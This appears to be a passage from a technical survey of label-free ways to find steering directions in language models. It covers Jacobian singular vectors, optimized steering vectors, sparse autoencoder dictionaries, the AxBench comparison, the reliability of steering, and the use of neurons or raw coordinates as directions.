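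They compared the directions with known factors in small transformers trained on artificial sequences. Each sequence was generated by three hidden variables, which kept their values from one token to the next with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The lens's singular vectors matched the three variables, in the predicted order, in every training run. The method found the variables without any labels, but it relies on them persisting for different lengths of time. If all three had persisted equally, their singular values would have been nearly equal, and the method could not have separated the variables from mixtures of them.

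The averaging can also favor other time scales. Ostrow and colleagues weighted the later tokens with a wave instead of equally, which picked out variables that changed at the matching speed in their artificial task. They suggest using this weighting to find fast-changing information in language, such as syntax.

### Names from the vocabulary

The directions with names are not the singular vectors themselves. Each token's direction is a mixture of them:

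vₜ = Σ σᵢ(aᵢ·uₜ)bᵢ

Here bᵢ and aᵢ are the i-th input and output singular vectors of J̄, and σᵢ is the corresponding singular value. In the toy generator, the "size" direction (2, 1) is 2.23 times the first singular vector, (0.85, 0.53), plus 0.20 times the second, (0.53, −0.85). Only the mixture has a name, because someone chose the output it should raise.

This avoids the inspection that most label-free methods require, but the vocabulary fixes the possible names in advance. The lens can show that an activation promotes a word nobody was looking for, but it has no dedicated direction for a factor that no single token expresses, such as giving the conclusion before the reasons. Many ordinary words also consist of several tokens. Of the 40,000 most frequent English words, 13,369 met Murphy and Brostow's criteria, which included being a single token in all five model families.

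Several tokens together can describe a direction found by another method. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) followed Lu and colleagues in taking the difference between Qwen3-32B's activations as an ordinary assistant and in other roles, and did this in 31 languages. They then approximated each difference as a positively weighted sum of a few token directions. The first token chosen was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four others.

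These words loosely fit an assistant, but it would be hard to guess from "subsidies" that the direction separates an assistant from a pirate. The lens lists words that a direction makes more likely, and a person still has to work out what they have in common.

### Steps of a fixed length

All of this concerns very small steps, while useful steering often takes large ones. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, search at the length they intend to use. They add a vector θ to an early layer at every token and adjust it to change a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, the objective is

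maximize Σ ‖hₜ(θ) − hₜ(0)‖², subject to ‖θ‖ = R

where hₜ(θ) is the later layer's activation at token t with the vector added, and R is the chosen length. The search needs no description of a behavior and can run on a single prompt.

For a very small R, it gives a singular vector again. Write θ = Rv, where v has length one, and let Jₜ be the Jacobian that describes how adding the same small vector at every position changes the activation at token t. Then hₜ(θ) − hₜ(0) ≈ RJₜv, and the sum becomes

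R² vᵀ(Σ JₜᵀJₜ)v

The factor R² is the same for every direction, so the best v is the top eigenvector of Σ JₜᵀJₜ. By the same argument as for image generators, this is also the top right singular vector of the matrix formed by stacking all the Jₜ.

This objective measures the length of the response at each token before adding, whereas the Jacobian lens adds up the Jacobians first. If a step changes the later layer by (2, 0) at one token and (−2, 0) at another, the two responses cancel in the lens, but here their squared lengths add up to 4 + 4 = 8. The search can therefore find directions whose effects are strong but differ between tokens, and such directions are less likely to have one consistent meaning.

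The ranking of directions can change as the step gets longer. For example, if a step of length r changes the later layer by 2r along one direction and by r³ along another, the changes at r = 0.1 are 0.2 and 0.001, so the first direction has the stronger effect. At r = 2 they are 4 and 8, so the second does. A search with finite steps can therefore find a direction that produces a behavior only when the step is large enough, even though a Jacobian at the starting point would rank that direction very low.

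No formula gives θ directly, so the search starts from a random θ and improves it gradually. Different starts can lead to different vectors, which Mack and Turner treat as a way to get variety. They can also require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, which helped most on larger models.

The effect depends heavily on the vector's length, R. Short vectors had no meaningful effect and long ones produced gibberish, but in most examples a length in between gave fluent, clearly different text. Random vectors of that length usually left the original answer unchanged or only rephrased it. Mack and Turner conclude that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length must point along something that later layers use.

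Their best evidence comes from a small model, Qwen-1.8B. They searched on a single arithmetic prompt and found a vector that made the model reason step by step. The vector raised accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11 to 63 percent, so its effect was not specific to that prompt. Most of their other evidence consists of example texts, and they left systematic measurements of fluency and variety for later work.

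### Adapters first, vectors afterwards

Mack and Turner also trained low-rank adapters, the small weight changes that SliderSpace uses for images. One adapter made the same model solve arithmetic problems in Portuguese. An adapter's effect depends on the input, so finding one that works does not prove that a direction with the same effect exists.

Another researcher tested how often one does, in Qwen1.5-14B. In each of 20 training runs, the researcher attached an adapter to each of the model's 48 layers and trained the adapters to make the model's token probabilities differ from the original model's. With that goal alone, the model spread its probability over too many tokens and wrote gibberish, so the researcher added a second term that rewarded confident predictions. To turn the adapters into vectors, the researcher took the difference between the average activations with and without them.

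The researcher then compared the effects of the adapters and the vectors on 96 new prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, described how each set of answers differed from the original model's, and a program measured how similar the descriptions were. Similarity ranged from about 0.71 to 0.86, and the researcher judged that five of the 20 sets of adapters corresponded well to a vector.

Three of the five vectors steered the model cleanly. One made it ask follow-up questions, one made it preachy and one made it more empathetic. The number of question marks rose with the scale of the first vector, except at a scale of 7, where the model sometimes rambled without producing a question mark. In the preachiness tests, output quality fell beyond a scale of about 4, and the other two vectors had a similar usable range.

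The fourth vector seemed to add a third character to the conversation, but subtracting it produced alliterative, poetic text. It may combine two separate behaviors, one of which appears only when the vector is subtracted. The fifth vector made the model identify itself as an AI more often but did not generalize well.

The similarity score only roughly separates good vectors from bad ones. One set of adapters made the model rude almost everywhere. Its vector did not reproduce the rudeness but still scored 0.80. The search used prompts designed to draw out unguarded answers, such as conversations between drunk friends, so the success rate of 3 in 20 may not apply to other prompts or models.

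### Looking for the smallest sufficient change

A search for large effects may return directions that mix several factors. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues look for the smallest change that produces a different behavior. In their example, a model reads a short biography and answers whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for middle-income occupations, such as accountant, it answers yes more often for men. This gives four classes of behavior, which depend on two concepts, occupation and gender.

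The method receives the classes but not the concepts. The classes can come from grouping prompts by how likely the model is to answer yes. An encoder then turns each activation into a short code ẑ, and training imposes two requirements:

1. A simple classifier, linear in ẑ before it converts scores to probabilities, must be able to predict the class.
2. For each pair of classes k and l, there must be at least one example from each whose codes differ by a shift δ in a single coordinate, so that ẑₗ ≈ ẑₖ + δ. Together, the shifts must use every coordinate.

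Goyal and colleagues prove that the first requirement recovers the true concepts only up to an arbitrary linear mixture and a shift. The second requirement is meant to remove the mixing. Going from a male to a female accountant should change one coordinate of ẑ, whereas in a mixed code it would change two. The contrastive methods for images made different edits distinguishable, and this method also requires some differences between behaviors to involve only one concept. Goyal and colleagues prove that if each concept is the only difference between some pair of classes, the code recovers the concepts up to their order and scale.

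The method was tested on artificial data with two or three known concepts. The table gives the DCI disentanglement score, which is 1 when each coordinate reflects a single concept. One comparison method trains the encoder only to reconstruct the data, and the other also trains it to predict the class. "Sparse" means that each observed value depends on only some of the concepts.

| Concepts | How the data mix them | Reconstruction | Reconstruction and prediction | Goyal and colleagues |
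|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Linear | 0.30 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Non-linear, sparse | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 2 | Non-linear, not sparse | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Linear | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| 3 | Non-linear, sparse | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 3 | Non-linear, not sparse | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.89 |

The advantage is large by this score but not by the average correlation between learned and true concepts, which in the last row was 0.89, against 0.86 for reconstruction and prediction.

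Goyal and colleagues generated these data to satisfy their assumption about single concepts, and they acknowledge that nobody can verify it in real cases where the concepts are unknown. The second requirement also seems lenient when concepts vary continuously, because a mixed code may contain a pair of examples that differ in one coordinate. Good scores on artificial data suggest that training tends to avoid such codes, but language models could still learn them.

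The tests in the table measure how well the code matches the concepts, not how well it works for steering. The encoder sits on top of the model's final layer, and changing one coordinate of ẑ does not by itself specify which vector to add to the residual stream. A person also has to choose the question and the behavior to explain, so the method is less open-ended than a search for any large effect.

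### A vector for almost any sentence

The search for large effects assumes that a vector with a strong, specific effect corresponds to something the model uses in its ordinary operation. There is good evidence against taking this for granted. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, showed that one can fit a vector to make GPT-2 write almost any given sentence. They started from a random vector z, added it to the model's activations and adjusted it to maximize

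Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the target sentence. The model itself stayed fixed.

They fitted vectors to sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia, then compared the generated text with the original sentences using BLEU, which measures matching word sequences and reaches 100 for an exact copy. Adding the vector after the attention step in the sixth of 12 layers gave 100, or 99.8 when they added it only at the first token. Adding it to the input gave 34, and just before the output, 7.

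GPT-2 seems unlikely to already have a separate feature for each of these sentences. Adjusting the 768 numbers in a vector can apparently make the layers above it produce text that the model would almost never write by itself. Likewise, when an optimizer finds a vector with a striking effect, that vector may not correspond to a feature the model already had.

Subramani and colleagues fitted eight vectors from different random starts to each of 64 sentences from books, and for 63 of the sentences all eight reproduced the sentence perfectly. In a sample of 20 sentences, the vectors for the same sentence lay close together, and averaging the eight vectors still gave a BLEU of 99.4. The middle layers therefore seem to relate vectors to sentences in an orderly way that is not an artifact of the optimizer.

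That order allowed limited editing. Subramani and colleagues separately averaged the vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews, then used the difference to change the tone of other reviews. Adding 0.5 or 1 times the difference left "the desserts were very bland" unchanged, while 1.5 and 2 times turned "bland" into "tasty". Larger steps often caused repetition.

The fitted vectors also start from a nearly empty text, whereas a steerable direction has to work from many starting points. Testing a vector on new prompts therefore partly answers the objection, and Mack and Turner's arithmetic vector passed such a test.

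### Hundreds of vectors for writing code

It is also not enough for a vector to work on new prompts. The 2024 post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* starts from a vector that Mack and Turner's method found in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, which made the model answer in Python. The researcher trained a second vector, perpendicular to the first, to produce the same average activations eight layers later. A third had to be perpendicular to both, and so on.

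The model's residual stream has 2,048 coordinates, so at most 2,048 vectors can be perpendicular to one another. More than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors made the model write code, mostly Python but sometimes apparently JavaScript, and the effect carried over to other types of prompts. Roughly the first 700 produced next-token probabilities very close to those produced by the original vector. Later vectors worked less and less reliably.

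This finding fits poorly with the simplest version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which one direction represents code and adding a vector perpendicular to it has no effect on code. The finding also confirms that perpendicular vectors can have the same effect.

Length may be part of the explanation. The original vector had a length of 7, while the others were much longer, and those the researcher shortened to 7 had no effect on code. Suppose later layers respond to a single direction w, and the original vector does not point exactly along it. The squared cosines between w and any set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1. If 800 perpendicular vectors all have the same cosine with w, that cosine is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035, so each must be at least 28 times as long as a vector along w to push equally far in that direction.

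Length is probably only part of the explanation. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it, so lengthening a vector with only a tiny component along w increases its effect only up to a point. The later layers may respond to many different directions, or to combinations that no single w describes.

*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* also reports that the average of two of these vectors sometimes produced code, but the averages of three and of 20 did not. These failures might mean that the vectors work in unrelated ways, or that averaging made them too short. The average of 20 perpendicular vectors of equal length is 1/√20, or about 22 percent, as long as each one, and the researcher had already found that shorter vectors stopped working. Rescaling the averages to the original length would be a fairer test.

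The post offers two explanations without endorsing either. One is that the model might represent a common concept such as code many times over, so that it can combine code with other concepts without interference. Two rarer behaviors, answering as an alien species and setting science problems, had far fewer matching vectors, which supports this explanation. But the researcher noticed this only afterwards and doubts that a model would need 800 copies.

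Alternatively, the vectors might be artificial inputs that exploit the later layers, like the vectors fitted to sentences. They are very long, which suggests this, but the search did not penalize length and might otherwise have found shorter ones. It is also unclear why an optimizer that could exploit the model freely would find so many vectors for code and so few for aliens.

Mack and Turner's search is less prone to this problem than the search for copies, because it fixes the vector's length and looks for the largest effect at that length. But fixing the length only makes artificial effects harder to produce, without ruling them out. The post proposes a more direct check: let the model write code without steering and see whether any of the 800 vectors are strongly present in its activations.

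## Language models: dictionaries of directions and tests of control

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions from a language model's activations on ordinary text, rather than searching for vectors with large effects. Training it requires no labels, but a dictionary may contain over 100,000 directions, and someone still has to work out what each one controls.

### From activations to a dictionary

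Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. An encoder turns an activation x into a code z, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation x̂:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

The code has one number for each dictionary entry, and far more entries than x has coordinates. The function σ keeps a number if it reaches that entry's learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. W_dec contains one vector d for each entry (a row in this notation, a column in others), so the decoder computes a weighted sum of directions:

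x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

This is the same sum that the linear representation hypothesis assumes. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of entries in z that are not zero. Using one more entry for an activation therefore pays only if it lowers the squared error by more than λ.

The simplest way to steer with entry f is to add αd_f to the residual stream. Jørgensen and Hansen instead fix the entry's activation at a chosen value c, decode the changed code, and add back the part of x that the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. Because the decoder is linear, the result simplifies to

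x′ = x + (c − z_f)d_f

So this is also a step along d_f, but its size varies by token. With c = 100, the step is 100 where the entry is inactive and 70 where its activation is 30. In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* reported that artificially activating an entry changed a model's behavior in predictable ways. The Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet came from a later dictionary of this kind.

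### What sparse activity rewards

Suppose two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and each is active only occasionally, independently of the other and with the same variance. The principal components are then (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), each of which mixes the two concepts. An activation of (3, 0) contains only the first concept. Rebuilding it takes one entry from a dictionary of the concept directions, but requires both principal components, with weights of 2.68 and 1.34. The sparsity penalty therefore favors the concept directions, even though they are not perpendicular.

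This depends on the concepts usually being inactive. If every activation contained both concepts, either dictionary would need two entries each time, and the penalty would not favor either one. Sparse activity is an example of the extra assumption that Locatello and colleagues proved necessary. The penalty can also favor entries that combine concepts instead of separating them. If formal texts were nearly always long, a single entry for "formal and long" would add λ once instead of twice.

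A sparse dictionary is more likely to capture rare concepts than a ranking by variance. A concept that is active at strength 10 on one token in a thousand has a variance of only about 0.1, so PCA would rank it below any unrelated property with a variance of 1. An autoencoder can still learn an entry for it, although Jørgensen and Hansen expect training to favor common topics.

The loss does not measure what later layers do with a direction. Mack and Turner's search does measure a vector's effect, but not whether the vector ever occurs. An entry that is active on recognizable text may still not reflect anything the model learned. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on random, untrained transformers produced similarly clean-looking entries.

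### A benchmark for steering

In *AXBENCH* (January 2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared autoencoder directions with other ways of making a model write about a given concept. They steered two Gemma 2 models from 2024, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from a published list of automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope's entries. They trained the methods that needed it on 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

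Each steered model answered instructions unrelated to the concept. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. For each concept and steering method, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 step sizes using half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

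They also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. The detection score below is the probability that a method ranks a random text containing the concept higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with a learned edit to the activations (LoReFT) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
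| One vector trained for both detection and steering (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder entry, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder entry, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting clearly scored highest, and its lead grew with model size. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the autoencoder directions stayed between 0.14 and 0.19. The autoencoders and the difference of averages were closer in a concept-by-concept comparison than in their mean scores. The difference of averages beat the autoencoders 58.7 percent of the time, counting ties as half a win.

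How well a method detected concepts was a poor predictor of how well it steered. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the first principal component, which detected concepts only moderately well. Using labelled examples to choose autoencoder entries raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

Larger steps made every steering method worse at following the instruction and, in the earlier layers, eventually worse at including the concept. The vector trained for both purposes gave the best trade-off. It was trained directly to make the model produce the example texts, which may explain why it did so much better than the probe. But direct optimization was not enough by itself, since another vector trained only to make those texts more likely scored 0.026.

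Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions explain at least part of the autoencoders' low scores. The automatic descriptions tend to name individual words and miss more abstract concepts. If an entry described as "legal terms" actually makes text more formal, it will score badly even if it has that effect every time.

### Better directions or better selection?

Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether human labels would give better results. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports, where users tag posts with topics like "baseball". For each dictionary entry, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the entry was active, and predicted a tag when that share exceeded a threshold. They scored each pair of entry and tag by how well these predictions matched the users' tags. After removing rare tags and entries that seemed unlikely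 to affect the output, they kept the 50 best pairs.

They steered the larger Gemma model with these entries at two layers, tuning the strength separately for each pair. On several forums, the average score came close to AxBench's LoRA result of about 0.6 for this model. Prompting still scored higher, but the gap had mostly closed on the rating for including the concept, so the remaining difference must come largely from fluency and following the instruction.

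The comparison with LoRA somewhat favors the autoencoders, because the LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts and the Stack Exchange tags are simpler. Prompting scored higher when Jørgensen and Hansen reran it on the tags, so LoRA might have improved too.

Other tests suggest selection caused much of the autoencoders' improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 randomly chosen entries, using their published descriptions, and got scores largely in line with AxBench's. The entries their procedure had selected did better than random ones, even with the original descriptions. Removing the filter for likely effects on the output made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement from selection came from matching entries to the tags.

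This result is compatible with AxBench's finding that choosing entries by detection did not help. Wu and colleagues had to find an entry for every concept on a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any tag that no entry matched well. Their result shows that the dictionary contains good directions for some topics and that AxBench underestimated it, but a user who wants a particular topic may not find an entry for it. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the autoencoders available for that model.

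The selection uses labels, even though the dictionary is trained without them. Someone with tagged posts could subtract average activations instead of using a dictionary. The labels are still useful for finding out what a dictionary contains, which was part of Jørgensen and Hansen's aim.

In one of their examples, with an "alcohol" entry active, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user about excessive drinking. This answer received a good score, 1.5 out of 2. With a "China" entry active, a request for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, produced a guide to Beijing, which scored zero because it did not follow the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe such steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

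### Why some behaviors resist steering

Some behaviors are much harder to steer than others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines why, using two-choice questions about 36 behaviors and the 2023 model Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each question, the study takes the activation for the answer that shows the behavior and subtracts the activation for the other answer. The steering vector is the average of 250 such differences.

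Two geometric measures predicted which behaviors these vectors could steer. The first is the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. For example, the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) average to the steering vector (1, 0), and so do (1, 3) and (1, −3). The average cosine is 0.995 for the first pair but only 0.32 for the second, because neither difference in the second pair points close to the steering vector's direction.

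The second measure is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the groups' average positions along the vector, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 apart, d′ is 4 when both standard deviations are 0.5, and 1 when both are 2. Behaviors with higher values on either measure had larger average steering effects and fewer anti-steerable samples, on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

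More training examples would probably not fix the unreliable behaviors. For most of the 36 behaviors, the vector from 150 training pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500. Changing the training prompts did not help much either. Seven kinds of prompt produced vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, and a behavior that was hard to steer with one kind tended to be hard to steer with the others. The study concludes that one straight direction is too simple for many behaviors.

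These measures require labelled pairs, so they can't be used to screen a dictionary entry until someone has chosen a behavior to test. Good separation along a vector also doesn't guarantee control, as AxBench showed with linear probes. The correlation with d′ applies to vectors made by subtracting averages, and a direction chosen specifically to separate two groups may behave differently.

The effect of a vector can change completely with the step size. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model toward four different tasks at four different step sizes. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked well for one task, but whose sum steered the model toward an unrelated task. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so the effects may be rare among directions found in other ways. Still, they show that a vector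 that works at one step size may not have a gradual effect as the step size changes, and that the effects of two vectors may not add up.

### Neurons as ready-made directions

A transformer already contains a large set of candidate directions. Each layer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, whose hidden units are called neurons. Each neuron computes a number a from the residual stream, and the block adds a times the neuron's own fixed vector w to the stream. One can also use w as a steering vector by adding it at any strength.

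The usual reason for training dictionaries instead of studying individual neurons is that many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things (Anthropic, 2023). For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping directions.

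Several studies in 2026 questioned this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons were as sparse a set of features as autoencoder entries, and used them to trace how a model computes its output. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in the last layer of that image model mostly to its architecture. After later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, at least 99 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in language models have one main job when positive and negative activations are treated separately.

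In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is an easier test than distinguishing those passages from near misses.

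These findings come from reading neurons and switching them off, so they do not establish that a single neuron's vector can steer a model, particularly if many neurons contribute to each prediction. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 percent. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

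In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the token "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

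The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), did test steering. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activated them most, automatic descriptions, and the words that the Jacobian lens associated with their output vectors. These vectors steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did, without labelled examples or further training. The neurons usually did worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. A user still has to specify the behavior, so the method searches for a known target among directions that the model already contains.

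A less controlled experiment shows how varied the effects of single neurons can be. *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, from the anonymous Neuron Persona Library, tests all 442,368 neurons of that model by adding each neuron's vector in both directions and asking "Who are you?" Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 (3.9 percent) identified the model as something other than an AI, including a smallpox virus. The added vectors were between 0.5 and 1.25 times as long as a typical activation. Without random vectors of the same length for comparison, it is hard to tell how much these replies depend on the neurons. The experiment also used only one question.

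### Reading and writing with raw coordinates

The coordinate axes of the residual stream are an even simpler set of candidates. Researchers found BigGAN's latent axes almost as interpretable as trained directions. Nalagatla and colleagues looked for concepts in language models using only the sign of each coordinate.

To define a concept, they took about 50 tokens that express it and kept the coordinates whose signs best distinguished these tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. A new token matches the concept if most of these coordinates have the expected sign. Detection scores, where 0.5 is chance, were above 0.99 for single tokens and between 0.82 and 0.96 in running text. A label-free version, which groups tokens with similar signs, found between 37,000 and 682,000 concepts, depending on the model and the vectors used.

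Nalagatla and colleagues compared this approach with a trained autoencoder on Gemma 3-4B. Signs detected concepts in single tokens slightly better, with a score of 0.990 against 0.971. The autoencoder classified whole documents more accurately when each method could use only one feature (89.1 against 83.7 percent), but the difference disappeared with 50 features.

Concepts were harder to control than to read. The coordinates used for reading could suppress a concept but not introduce it. Flipping their signs lowered the scores of the concept's tokens, but only after about 200 to 500 coordinates had changed. Forcing the signs toward the expected pattern had no effect.

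To introduce a concept, the researchers built a different pattern by summing the vectors that the model uses to score the concept's tokens and keeping only the sign of each coordinate. They added this pattern to the input of the last matrix in the attention blocks of several middle layers, and stopped once the concept appeared. Since that matrix is linear, the edit should amount to adding a fixed vector to the residual stream at each of these layers, apart from any rescaling. Given the opening "Yesterday I went to the", Gemma wrote about a supermarket with the food pattern and about a mother in pain in the hospital with the emotion pattern.

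Across four models and twelve concepts, this produced fluent text containing the concept in 60 to 77 percent of cases, as judged by a language model. A coordinate's importance for writing a concept was almost unrelated to its importance for reading it, with rank correlations between 0.01 and 0.11. Single coordinates were therefore useful for detecting a concept, but steering required combining many. The comparison with the trained autoencoder covered only detection, so it remains open which of the two gives better steering vectors.
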